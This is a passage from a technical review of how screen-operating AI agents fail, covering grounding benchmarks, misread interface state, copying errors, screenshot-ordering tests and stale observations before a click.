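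Scores on ScreenSpot-v2 are near the maximum. The system in *GroundAnything* (2026) gets 95.60%, which is about 56 misses in 1,272 items. The same system gets 81.21% on OSWorld-G. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best model at the benchmark's release got 18.9%. *MHVF* (2026) now lists 87.9% for GUI-Lens, which has OpenAI's GPT-5.5 work on progressively smaller crops of the screenshot. UI-Vision looks like the hardest of the four benchmarks. The highest score in Kumar and colleagues' comparison is 53.1%, from POINTS-GUI-G-8B, a small open model trained for grounding. These scores come from separate papers with different set-ups, and other systems may do better.

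Small targets account for much of the difficulty. Li and colleagues found that all four models they examined on ScreenSpot-v2 were less accurate on smaller targets. *Seg2Click* (2026) compares two models trained in the same way, one with 0.8 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. The larger model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 10.94 points higher overall. The gap was 13.90 points for targets that cover at most 0.01% of the image and 4.62 points for those that cover more than 0.1%. On an average ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot, a square target that covers 0.01% of the image is about 24 pixels wide.

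Icons are also harder to locate than text. In *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model found 88.7% of text targets in office software but only 62.3% of icons. Across the benchmark's six categories of software, its accuracy was 19 to 33 percentage points lower on icons than on text. Li and colleagues classify a target as an icon only if it has no text label, so the model has to work out what the symbol means before it can locate it. Some of these misses are probably failures to recognize the icon.

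### The same model at 37% and 85%

Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, ARGUS (June 2026), compares methods for estimating when a click is likely to be wrong. To do this, they first had to record how often seven models hit the target on all four datasets:

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3% | 27.4% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.7% | 44.7% | 53.5% | 28.2% |
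| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 87.8% | 40.7% | 51.3% | 21.4% |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.5% | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 34.1% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.4's score drops from 87.0% to 36.7% when only the dataset changes. The ranking of the models changes too. GPT-5.4 scores slightly lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-v2 but about twice as high on OSWorld-G. Larger models don't always score higher, since POINTS-GUI-G-8B beats a model nine times as large on every dataset.

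For the open models, the ScreenSpot scores in the table are close to those reported elsewhere. *POINTS-GUI-G* reports 59.9% for its own model on ScreenSpot-Pro, 1.6 points more than Kumar and colleagues measured. Published scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the two ScreenSpot datasets are also within about two points of those in the table. Scores on OSWorld-G are less consistent. Wang, Sikka and colleagues cite 64.2% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, about 13 points above the score in the table, and it is unclear why.

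For commercial models, however, Kumar and colleagues' ScreenSpot-Pro scores are far below other published results. They measured 36.7% for GPT-5.4 but cite a public score of 85.4%, more than twice as high. They measured 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while *POINTS-GUI-G* lists its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, at 72.7%.

Tools explain most of the difference for GPT-5.4. In the run that reached 85.4%, it could use Python to crop and enlarge the screenshot repeatedly before answering. Kumar and colleagues allowed one look and no tools so they could compare all seven models under the same conditions. The gap of almost 49 points suggests that GPT-5.4 can usually recognize a small control once it is enlarged but often can't locate it in a single view of the whole screen.

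Resizing is a smaller part of the explanation. Kumar and colleagues shrank the images for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Anthropic's limit of 1,568 pixels on the longer side, which cuts the width of an average ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot by about half and that of the largest ones by about three quarters. But OpenAI's service accepts screenshots at full 4K resolution, and GPT-5.4 scored only 2.6 points higher than Claude.

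The output format can also cause errors. Kumar and colleagues asked for positions as fractions between 0 and 1, whereas Claude normally uses pixels and Gemini uses a 1000 by 1000 grid. Claude gave pixels in about 10% of its answers until a longer prompt reduced this to about 1%. In about 10% of its clicks, Gemini gave one coordinate as a fraction and the other as a number up to 1000, and the software rejected those answers. On a screen 3,267 pixels wide, rounding a fraction to two decimal places can shift a click by up to 16 pixels, enough to miss a 24-pixel icon even if the model aimed at the center.

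None of this fully explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 44.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2, where a model with 7 billion parameters found 88%. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini a subset of 300 items and analyzed 273 answers, which they grouped by the model's stated confidence. One group of 125 answers was 95.2% correct, and the other 148 were 2.0% correct. Together that is 122 correct answers out of 273, or 44.7%, so the other 27 items seem to have been left out of the score rather than counted as wrong. Kumar and colleagues take the sharp split between the groups as evidence that Gemini's confidence is informative. It could also mean that something specific went wrong on about half of the requests, since generally poor vision would be unlikely to produce such a sharp split. Either way, 44.7% is a doubtful estimate of how well Gemini points in ordinary use.

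When choosing a model, the relevant score is the one measured under the conditions in which the agent will work. For GPT-5.4 in professional software, 36.7% is the better estimate if the agent clicks after viewing the full screen once, and 85.4% is closer if it enlarges the relevant region before every click.

### Changing the page and the wording

All four benchmarks show each screen in one fixed state. Real pages change with a redesign, a dark theme or the browser's zoom setting, so Wang, Sikka and colleagues tested the same targets under several conditions. They used saved web pages from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks, and chose 390 steps. They checked each one by hand and kept it only if the target's box and the instruction were right in all four versions of the page:

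- the original page
- a version with a random visual style and the buttons in a different order
- a version at 70% zoom
- a version with smaller text but the same layout

Each target also has a direct instruction that names it, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational instruction that gives its position relative to the nearest other control, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". This makes 3,120 combinations of page and instruction.

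The three models share a base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B adds further training on about 50 billion tokens of data about graphical interfaces. GTA1-7B starts from UI-TARS and adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicking in the right place. Each model answered every item twice, once with written reasoning and once without, and the accuracies below are averages of the two.

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
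|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

On the original pages, relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points. UI-TARS was better than its base model at finding a named element but 10 points worse at finding one by its position. This roughly fits Jin and colleagues' finding that the same model often ignored instructions. A model that ignores the word "above" may click "Email" instead of the element above it. Written reasoning reduced the gap for UI-TARS from 63.3 to 48.7 points, so at least some of the information was available to it. For GTA1, reasoning lowered accuracy in every condition.

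Wang, Sikka and colleagues don't report how well people do on the relational instructions, so some of the errors may come from awkward wording. An agent also tends to name its target when it can, but a name doesn't always identify a single target. If a page lists ten employees with an "Edit" button beside each, the agent has to find the button next to the right employee's name.

Scores fell by 3 to 8 points at 70% zoom, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. Wang, Sikka and colleagues conclude that the models remember where elements usually appear, and they describe clicks that landed where the target had been before the zoom. A simpler possible cause is that the targets were smaller, since a button at 70% zoom keeps only 49% of its area. Testing the models on targets that are shrunk but not moved would help separate the two explanations.

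The researchers then tried to repair UI-TARS with light training that adjusted only 0.042% of its parameters, using 6,500 or about 25,000 examples from altered pages. No version improved average accuracy, and the larger set made the results worse. Training on ordinary screenshots from other datasets didn't help either. These failures are weak evidence against training in general, because GTA1's heavier training had already raised relational accuracy from 35.0% to 65.8%.

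### Flip rate

A change to the page can affect many individual clicks and still leave the average almost the same. Wang, Sikka and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, which is the share of items whose outcome changes between the original and the altered page. If b items go from right to wrong and c items go from wrong to right, out of n, then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net loss in accuracy = (b − c) / n

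Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 items right. After a redesign, it fails 8 of those 80 but gets 7 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy falls by only one point, to 79%, even though 15 outcomes have changed.

The actual results for a new visual style are close to this. Each of the three models took the test in four configurations of instruction and reasoning, so there are 4,680 pairs for each type of change:

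| Change to the page | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| New style and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Zoom and restyling changed almost the same number of outcomes, but under restyling the new successes largely offset the new failures. A redesign could still hurt a business that uses an agent for ten particular forms if the agent starts failing on one of them, since success on a different form would not make up for it.

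Some of these flips may not be caused by changes to the page, because a model can answer differently when it sees the same screenshot twice. Wang, Sikka and colleagues don't report a flip rate for unchanged pages, but their paper has two sets of results for the untrained UI-TARS model. For direct instructions at 70% zoom, the flip rate is 13.1% in one set and 11.8% in the other, which suggests that repeated runs vary a little. Running the model twice on the original pages would give a baseline flip rate to subtract.

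### What kind of mistake each miss was

Wang, Sikka and colleagues also sorted examples of failures by type, though they give no counts. Some are clear pointing errors. For example, one model correctly described the "Notifications" option and its neighbors in the sidebar, but gave coordinates somewhere else. In another case, a model was asked to click the "First Name" field but clicked the label above it, so it chose the wrong element.

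In one borderline case, a model asked for the link to the left of "Side effects" correctly named "Interactions" in its reasoning but clicked a link on the right. The paper classifies this as a spatial reasoning error, but it is a pointing error because the model had identified the right target. The distinction affects the remedy. Having the model select from a list of elements would probably have prevented this error, but it would not prevent an agent from choosing the wrong entry.

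### What the benchmarks leave out

Point-in-box accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent chose the right type of action. On many desktops, one click on a file selects it, a double click opens it and a right click brings up a menu, but all three have the same correct point. Dragging needs two correct points, so an agent that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would complete 81% of drags. UI-Vision includes a separate task on predicting actions, but Kumar and colleagues used only the part on finding elements.

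The benchmarks also count every miss as equally bad. Scaled distance doesn't solve this, because a near miss can be more dangerous than a distant one. In a crowded toolbar, a click just outside the target often hits the next button, while a click far away may land on an empty part of the page. A better measure would record which element each wrong click hit and whether its effect could be undone. Wang, Sikka and colleagues could identify these elements, because they build their screenshots from saved web pages that still contain the list of elements.

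A benchmark item also normally comes with a correct instruction and a target that is on the screen. An agent must write its own instruction, and if it is on the wrong page, it may look for a button that isn't there. Of the four benchmarks, only OSWorld-G tests for missing targets, through its refusal items.

The results for small models may not apply to the strongest ones. All the evidence on zoom and relational instructions comes from three 7-billion-parameter models that share an ancestor and were tested only on web pages. Their accuracy on relational instructions ranged from 35.0% to 65.8% although they are the same size, so training matters a great deal, and the results give no trend for predicting a much larger model's score. GPT-5.5's 87.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro shows that a frontier model with cropping can find most small targets when they are described directly. That score is little evidence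 of how well it would follow a relational instruction such as "the button above 'Email'", or of how many of its hits would become misses after a redesign. The GUI-Perturbed dataset is public, so developers could run current models on it with and without their zoom tools.

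## Errors in reading text, values, states and changes

An agent can find the right element on a screen and still misread what the screen shows. *ECHOES* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills on screenshots of real applications. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model for operating interfaces, hit the right element 81.3% of the time when given a description of what to look for, but correctly named the selected options and values only 37.0% of the time. Such misreadings can make an accurate click the wrong action, as when an agent mistakes a ticked checkbox for an empty one and removes the tick by clicking it.

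### Visible and hidden state

Of the five parts of desktop state that Pillai and colleagues distinguish, a screenshot directly shows only the visible interface, and an agent has to infer the rest from whatever traces they leave:

| Part of the state | What the agent may need to know | Possible trace on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Visible interface | Is "Create badge" greyed out? | The button itself |
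| Hidden application state | Which window will receive the next keystroke? What is on the clipboard? | A cursor for the window, usually nothing for the clipboard |
| Files on disk | Did the last save succeed? | Perhaps one character in the title bar |
| Running processes | Is the program frozen or just slow? | Often nothing until somebody clicks |
| Task context | Has the user changed the recipient? | A message, perhaps in another window |

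An agent that overlooks the mark beside an unsaved file's name has misread the screen. Wrongly assuming that the clipboard still holds a table copied ten steps ago is not a screen-reading error, because the clipboard's contents aren't visible. To check them, the agent has to take an action, such as pasting into an empty document.

Both problems can occur together. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that involve several Windows applications, describes an agent that copied data from Excel to paste into Word. The switch to Word failed, and the agent pasted the data back into the Excel sheet. According to the paper, this happened because the agent did not confirm which window was active before using the clipboard. The clipboard's contents were hidden, but the agent could probably have seen on the screen that Excel was still in front.

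Shen and colleagues note that people cope well with hidden save states, but agents are still unreliable when success depends on confirming that a saved or exported file exists.

### Reading a single screen

Guo and colleagues built a test of 9,061 questions from records of agents operating real applications, including failed runs, and people checked every question. Four of the seven question types concern the state of a whole screen: which navigation tab is active, whether a dialog or other layer is in front, whether something blocks the requested action, and which options and values the user has selected. In one question about selected values, the correct answer is a 30% down payment and 36 installments.

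The scores below are out of 100. The first column, for comparison, is the share of elements that the model located correctly.

| Model | Locating an element | Active tab | Layer in front | Blocked or not | Selected options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.3 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.9 | 69.1 | 79.6 | 76.2 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.8 | 70.7 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 41.5 |
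| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 81.3 | 67.5 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 37.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 71.0 | 54.5 | 79.9 | 76.8 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, retrained | 82.1 | 72.4 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 47.1 |

Every model did worst on questions about selected options. This may be partly because of the format, since a model may have to name several selected options but can often guess whether something is blocked. The differences between models on these questions are also uncertain, because the test has only 118 of these questions and the six-point gap between the two Qwen3-VL models amounts to seven questions.

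Guo and colleagues trained the model in the last row themselves, so it may have had an advantage on their test. They didn't run these questions on any large commercial models, which may read such screens much better.

### Setting a control to an exact value

Many tasks require an agent to put a control into a particular state, such as moving a volume slider to 70. If the slider is 200 pixels wide and runs from 0 to 100, each unit takes up 2 pixels, so the agent has to release the handle 140 pixels from the left end. An error of 6 pixels, which would be harmless on most buttons, sets the volume to 67 or 73.

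*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,209 screenshots from desktop, web and phone applications. For each screenshot, the model gave one point to locate the control and a second to show where to act to reach the exact setting. The best model, UGround-7B, located the control in 53.0% of cases but found the right place to act in only 22.8%. It found the right place most often on web pages, at 32.8%. Sliders caused much more trouble than steppers, the plus and minus buttons that change a value one unit at a time.

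These failures look more like pointing errors than misread values. When Ji and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its own description of the target as a hint, its average success rate barely changed, from 10.0% to 10.2%. When they instead gave it a box that it had drawn around the target in a separate step, the rate rose to 21.3%. The model could evidently find many of the targets when locating them was a separate step, much as GPT-5.4 found small controls once it could enlarge them.

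The absolute scores are out of date, because the commercial models in the test were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test is harder than real use in one respect, since the agent gets a single attempt on a still picture. In a live application, an agent could nudge the slider back from 73, but only if it read the value correctly. *FineState-Bench* (2025), an earlier version of the test, defined the task as a sequence of actions.

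### Copying long strings

Sometimes an agent has to copy text from the screen character by character, and then even a very low error rate matters. If a model reads each character correctly with probability a, independently of the others, it gets a string of n characters entirely right with probability aⁿ:

| Accuracy per character | "Mira" (4 characters) | Account number (22) | Access key (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
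| 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 52.6% |

The independence assumption is a simplification. The other letters in an ordinary word help the model guess one it can't read, but those in a random key don't.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) includes an unusually direct test of how having to copy text exactly from an image affects performance. The paper proposes defending against malicious instructions hidden in documents by turning the text into an image before the model reads it, so the researchers could test each model on the same content in both forms. On customer-service tasks, the success rates of three models were only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points lower with images. On 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%, while Kimi K2.6 stayed at 65%.

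The paper's explanation is that a model needs only the meaning of a customer's record but must reproduce a line of code exactly to edit it. A single wrong character can make the edit fail. With 100 tasks, the estimate of the drop is imprecise. The images were plain black text on white, so shrunken screenshots could well be harder to copy from. A failed edit gives the agent a chance to notice the mistake, but a web form may accept a wrong account number without showing an error.

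A wrong string in a form can also come from the software that types it, even when the model read the screen correctly. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents work, found that the software carrying out their keystrokes typed ">" when the model asked for "<" and dropped accented characters. *WindowsWorld* found a similar problem with Chinese keyboard settings, which treated the simulated keystrokes as phonetic input and garbled the text. To find the cause, an investigator has to compare the string on the source screen, the string the model asked to type, and the string that ended up in the field.

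Asking a person to check the result reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (2026), 178 people judged whether two strings were identical. Laying one string over the other made them faster, and more accurate on long strings, but the average error rate was still at least 4%.

Developers' safety documents have put such errors under a broader heading. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), about an early web agent, lists "model mistakes" as a risk area alongside harmful tasks and malicious instructions. OpenAI was concerned about mistakes that are hard to reverse, and its precautions included having the agent ask the user to confirm critical actions. Its later *o3 CUA system card* defines the category as actions "misaligned with the user's intent", which covers a miscopied account number and many other errors.

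### Misread or forgotten

An agent may read a value correctly and enter the wrong one twenty steps later. Shen and colleagues classify picking the wrong cell as a visual error and forgetting a copied value as a failure to keep track of the task. The final result often doesn't show which error occurred, as with the shopping-cart totals that left out the most expensive item.

In an example from Guo and colleagues, an agent had to find the dates of Paris Fashion Week in a browser and create a reminder in another app. It saw only the current screenshot, so after leaving the browser it had to rely on its own notes. At step 5 it wrote down June 18 to 23, 2024, and it kept those dates in its notes until it had made the reminder. If the reminder had been wrong, checking the notes from step 5 would have helped show whether the agent had misread the dates or had read them correctly and lost them later.

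Guo and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. A model first writes a summary of a screenshot. It then answers the same question twice, once from the screenshot and once from its summary alone. For each type of question, they calculate

G = max(0, S_V − S_M)

where S_V is the score with the screenshot and S_M is the score with the summary. A low S_V means that the model misreads the screen. A large G means that it can answer while looking at the screen but not from its own notes.

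UI-TARS-1.5-7B identified the active tab in 54.5% of cases from the screenshot but in only 15.5% from its notes, so most of the tabs it had recognized were missing or wrong in the notes. Better notes would help it with this task. Qwen3-VL-8B identified selected options in 34.7% of cases from the screenshot and 32.2% from its notes. Better notes would barely help it here, because it had already misread most of the screenshots.

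G doesn't show how the information was lost. The model may have left the tab out of its summary, recorded it wrongly, or misunderstood its own note. Reading the summaries could show which happened. The model uses each summary only once, so the test doesn't measure how values disappear from notes over a long task.

Another experiment shows how much an agent can depend on its notes. On recorded phone tasks, Guo and colleagues' model chose the recorded action in 68.6% of steps with its current notes, 57.4% with outdated notes and 53.4% without any. They had trained the model to work from notes, so an agent that keeps several old screenshots might lose less accuracy.

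### Putting screenshots in order

Desktop-Delta Bench (July 2026) tests whether models understand how one screen leads to another. Pillai and colleagues recorded people doing 50 office tasks in about 15 Linux applications, from editing a spreadsheet to recovering from a frozen word processor. They drew 3,209 possible test items from the recordings, had a second person check each one, and kept 2,013.

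Of these, 463 are ordering problems. The model sees three screenshots, labeled A, B and C at random, and has to put them in chronological order. Seconds or minutes of work may separate them. In 105 of the problems, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to mark it as unrelated and order the other two. The model isn't told in advance whether there is an unrelated screenshot, so there are 12 possible answers and random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. If it were told, there would be six possible answers and random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

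Eight models took the test, each with two settings for how much reasoning or output it could use. These are the results with the larger setting and no description of the task:

| Model | All three in order | Unrelated screenshot found | Unrelated found and other two in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8% | 91.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 87.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 86.7% | 44.8% |
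| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.0% | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 37.4% | 83.8% | 44.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.4% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Holo3.1-35B | 32.1% | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 27.9% | 81.0% | 40.0% |

The best scores in any setting were 65.1% for three related screenshots and 65.7% for sets with an unrelated one, both from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Pillai and colleagues allowed up to three retries per item and kept the best result, so scores from a single attempt would probably be lower.

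The two best-scoring models had similar scores but different abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 found the unrelated screenshot in 91 of 105 cases, but it put the remaining two in order in only 47 of those 91, about what chance would give. Gemini ordered them correctly in 62 of 96. Most of the models that were good at recognizing a screen from another task were close to chance at telling which of the other two came first. It is unclear why these pairs were so hard when Opus put more than half of the full sets in order. The different mixes of tasks in the two groups may partly explain it.

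Some models also tended to repeat the order in which they received the screenshots. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the six possible orders, each order would account for about 17% of them. For GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, the order received (A-B-C) made up 38% to 46% of the wrong answers, and its reverse (C-B-A) made up at most 5.5%. Shuffling the screenshots revealed this tendency, which would have produced correct answers if the screenshots had always appeared in the true order.

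Adding a description of the task had a mixed effect. On average, the models found the unrelated screenshot 6.9 percentage points more often but put three related ones in order 2.2 points less often. This may be because a description of the goal helps identify the screens that belong to the task but gives less information about their order. All eight models improved on tasks about hidden state, such as reopening a document to check a save, but got worse on tasks that required choosing the right source, such as the current version of a contract.

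Without the description, most models did about as well on the hidden-state tasks as on the others. This doesn't show that they can detect hidden state in general, because the reviewers discarded every set whose order a person could not work out from the pictures. The test therefore excludes changes that leave no trace.

### Working out what happened between two screens

Each of the other 1,550 items is a pair of screenshots taken before and after a single action. The model has to identify whether the person clicked, dragged, scrolled, typed text or pressed a key combination, and give the details, such as the click position or the exact text.

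Clicks make up 70.8% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "click" would be right most of the time. Pillai and colleagues therefore report an F1 score for each type of action:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For clicks, P is the share of the model's "click" answers that were correct, and R is the share of actual clicks it recognized. Always answering "click" gives an F1 of 0.83 for clicks and 0 for every other action. The best scores were 0.96 for clicks, 0.95 for typed text, 0.76 for drags, 0.72 for scrolling and 0.66 for key combinations. Even the best model recognized only 63.4% of the drags.

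Recognizing the action was often easier than recovering its details. GPT-5.6 Sol was best at detecting typing, but it gave the exact text in only about 67% of the cases it detected. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 84.4%. The answer had to match every space and line break, so some of these errors would be harmless in practice. No model recovered more than 46.4% of the key combinations exactly.

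*EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on 3,000 items from recordings of web browsing. The best of 28 models, Gemini 3 Flash, put sets of three to five screenshots in the correct order 58.3% of the time, versus 8.0% for random answers. It chose correctly between clicking, typing and selecting 75.0% of the time, and 65.4% of the time when it also had to give any typed or selected value.

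Yang and colleagues also showed the models a screen and asked which of two other screens came next. When the wrong option was from a different recording, Gemini chose correctly 99.7% of the time. When it was a later screen from the same task, accuracy fell to 67.9%, and 13 of the 28 models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5-mini scored 38.7%, which is far enough below chance to suggest that it tends to choose the screen where the task is further along. An agent with the same tendency might overestimate its progress.

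Low resolution explains some of the errors, but not the failure to reject the later screen. Yang and colleagues had shrunk the screenshots to 512 pixels on the longer side, which makes small text very hard to read. When they doubled that length for eight Qwen models, all eight got better at naming the action and its value, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. They got better at rejecting the later screen in some cases and worse in others.

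### What this means for a live agent

A live agent normally receives its screenshots in order and has a record of its own actions, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the order of events. A 35% error rate on Desktop-Delta Bench therefore doesn't mean that an agent misjudges a third of its steps. EvoGUI ranked five models in almost the same order as OSWorld did, but five models are too few to establish a link between EvoGUI scores and success on whole tasks. A live agent also knows its task, so the scores with a task description are more relevant to it than those without.

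A live agent has to judge whether its last action worked. Ordering screenshots tests part of this skill, because the model has to notice the signs that distinguish an edited document from a saved one. Knowing the action could make the judgment easier, because the agent knows what change to look for, or harder, if the agent sees the result it expects. Neither benchmark tests the effect of knowing the action, because both withhold it.

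Pillai and colleagues' before-and-after pairs leave out most cases in which an action fails. Reviewers removed 1,182 of the 2,732 pairs because the effect was unclear or more than one action could have produced it. A click that does nothing leaves two identical images, so they would have removed that pair too. Guo and colleagues' before-and-after questions are closer to what an agent needs, because the model has to describe what changed, for example that an alarm switched from off to on. The models they tested scored between 58.5 and 79.2 out of 100, but the test doesn't separately measure how often a model reports a change that never happened.

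A more direct test would give the model both screenshots and the action, make the action fail in half the cases, and ask whether it had worked. The researchers could then count how often the model accepted a failed action and how often it rejected a successful one. For the badge task, the first number would be the chance that an agent tells Mira the badge is ready after clicking "Create badge" and getting no badge.

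## Screens that change before the agent acts

Even a screenshot that the agent read correctly can become a stale observation while the model works out its next action. Pillai and colleagues attribute the mismatch to delays in the model's computation, in the network and in the drawing of the screen. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, formally define the stale action that can result. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 if it is not. An action is stale if

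v(a, screenshot) = 1 and v(a, screen at the moment of the action) = 0

### Correct readings that go out of date

Suppose 6.5 seconds pass between a screenshot and the click that follows from it. Ordinary events can then turn a sensible click into a harmful one:

| What happens | Screenshot at 0 s | Change | Click at 6.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dialog appears | "Create badge" is in plain view | At 2 s, an update dialog opens with "Restart now" over the same spot | The computer restarts |
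| A list reorders while loading | Mira is in the second row | At 1 s, another entry loads above her and Milo moves into the second row | Milo's record opens |
| An animation settles | A panel is sliding in from the right, with "Save" at x = 1500 | At 0.3 s, the panel stops, with "Save" at x = 1300 and "Delete" at x = 1500 | The file is gone |

The animation case differs slightly from the other two because the screenshot shows a layout that existed only for an instant. Su and colleagues call this a premature observation. A longer pause before the screenshot would prevent it, but no single pause suits every action. In their OSWorld runs, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, and the slowest 1% of cases took about 16 seconds or more. The half-second pause in Anthropic's sample code would often be too short, but a 16-second pause would add more than five minutes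 to a 20-step task.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that outdated information alone can cause such failures. In one of its tasks, a banner pushes a button out of place two seconds after the page appears. The open model Qwen3.8-27B missed the button in all 100 trials when its click was left unchanged. When the software moved the click to the button's position in the newest screenshot, without calling the model again, the click hit in all 100 trials. In another task, the agent always managed to click a balloon that stayed still until the click, but failed every time the balloon drifted at 8 pixels per second. The model had recognized the target and chosen the right action, but its information about the target's position was out of date.

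### How long the delay is

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time from screenshot to action for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The mean was 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is wide, from about 3.9 to 9.1 seconds, and the measurements cover only one model on one virtual machine. The same model averaged 4.06 seconds on a simple checkout page.

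Other studies give a rough idea of how much the delay varies. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) reports model time and number of steps per task, and dividing the first by the second gives the time per step. A similar calculation is possible for Su and colleagues' main model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

| Model | Seconds per step | What the figure covers |
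|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | Model time, 100 browser tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.5 | Model time, 100 browser tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | Model time, 100 browser tasks |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.3 | Response time, one notification task |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.5 | Screenshot to action, ten OSWorld tasks |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | about 16 | Model time, 100 OSWorld tasks |

Model time doesn't include sending the screenshot or delivering the click, so the full delay is somewhat longer. The tasks and hardware also differ. Still, the 6.5-second figure clearly doesn't apply to every agent, and newer models aren't always faster. MiMo-V2.6-Flash takes more than ten times as long per step as the older GPT-5.4, perhaps because it reasons for longer.

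A long delay does harm only if something relevant changes during it. In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the screen changed somewhere between screenshot and action in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of the actions that had a target. If changes near the target were independent, an agent making 20 clicks would have a 21% chance of encountering at least one (1 − 0.988^20), though some would be harmless.

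Stale observations are much more common on live web pages. On tasks with dashboards, carousels and games, the target had changed before the agent acted in 15.9% of cases when Su and colleagues switched off the part of their system that cancels outdated actions. OSWorld's desktop changes little on its own, so its results are a poor guide to how often observations go stale on a busy website.

### Events between screenshots

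Some events start and end between screenshots. If a message stays up for d seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every T seconds, the chance of catching it is d/T, as long as d is shorter than T. Li and Shi put the usual interval at 3 to 5 seconds. With a 4-second interval, an agent would miss a 2-second message half the time. In the badge task, that message might be "Name already in use". The screenshots before and after it would look the same, so the agent would have no visible evidence that the page had rejected the name.

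Li and Shi tested a remedy on 100 browser tasks built around changing or spoken content. Their software samples the screen about three times a second, sends the model frames in which something has changed, transcribes speech, and has the model write down what it sees. On the ten tasks with short notifications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 4 successes to 9 and GPT-5.4 from 2 to 8. On the ten with screen recordings, Claude went from 4 to 9 and GPT-5.4 from 5 to 8.

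However, much of the overall improvement came from the new prompt format, which includes a list of the elements on the page. Across all 100 tasks, Claude's score rose from 38 to 57 with this format alone and to 82 with the full system. Gemini 3 Flash did worse with the extra frames, scoring 45 with the full system and 57 without them. Processing the frames also takes time, and Claude's successes at fast games fell from 5 in 10 to 2 in 10.

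When Su and colleagues repeated the test without the element list, the benefit disappeared. MiMo-V2.6-Flash succeeded in 36.7% of runs on notification tasks with or without the extra frames, and its success on videos fell from 37.5% to 29.2% with them. This casts doubt on whether extra frames are enough by themselves, but it doesn't refute Li and Shi's results, because Su and colleagues used a different model and left out the tasks that needed sound.

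### Looking again just before the click

Xu proposes a check that compares the screen with the agent's screenshot immediately before each click. It needs no further call to a model:

1. Take a new screenshot and compare the 160 by 160 pixels around the intended click with the same area in the old one. Stop if their structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, is below 0.92.
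2. Compare the rest of the screen. Stop if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed by more than 20 of the 255 gray levels. On a 1920 by 1080 display, that is about 4,100 pixels, the area of a square 64 pixels wide.
3. Compare the lists of open windows. Stop if there is a new window with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

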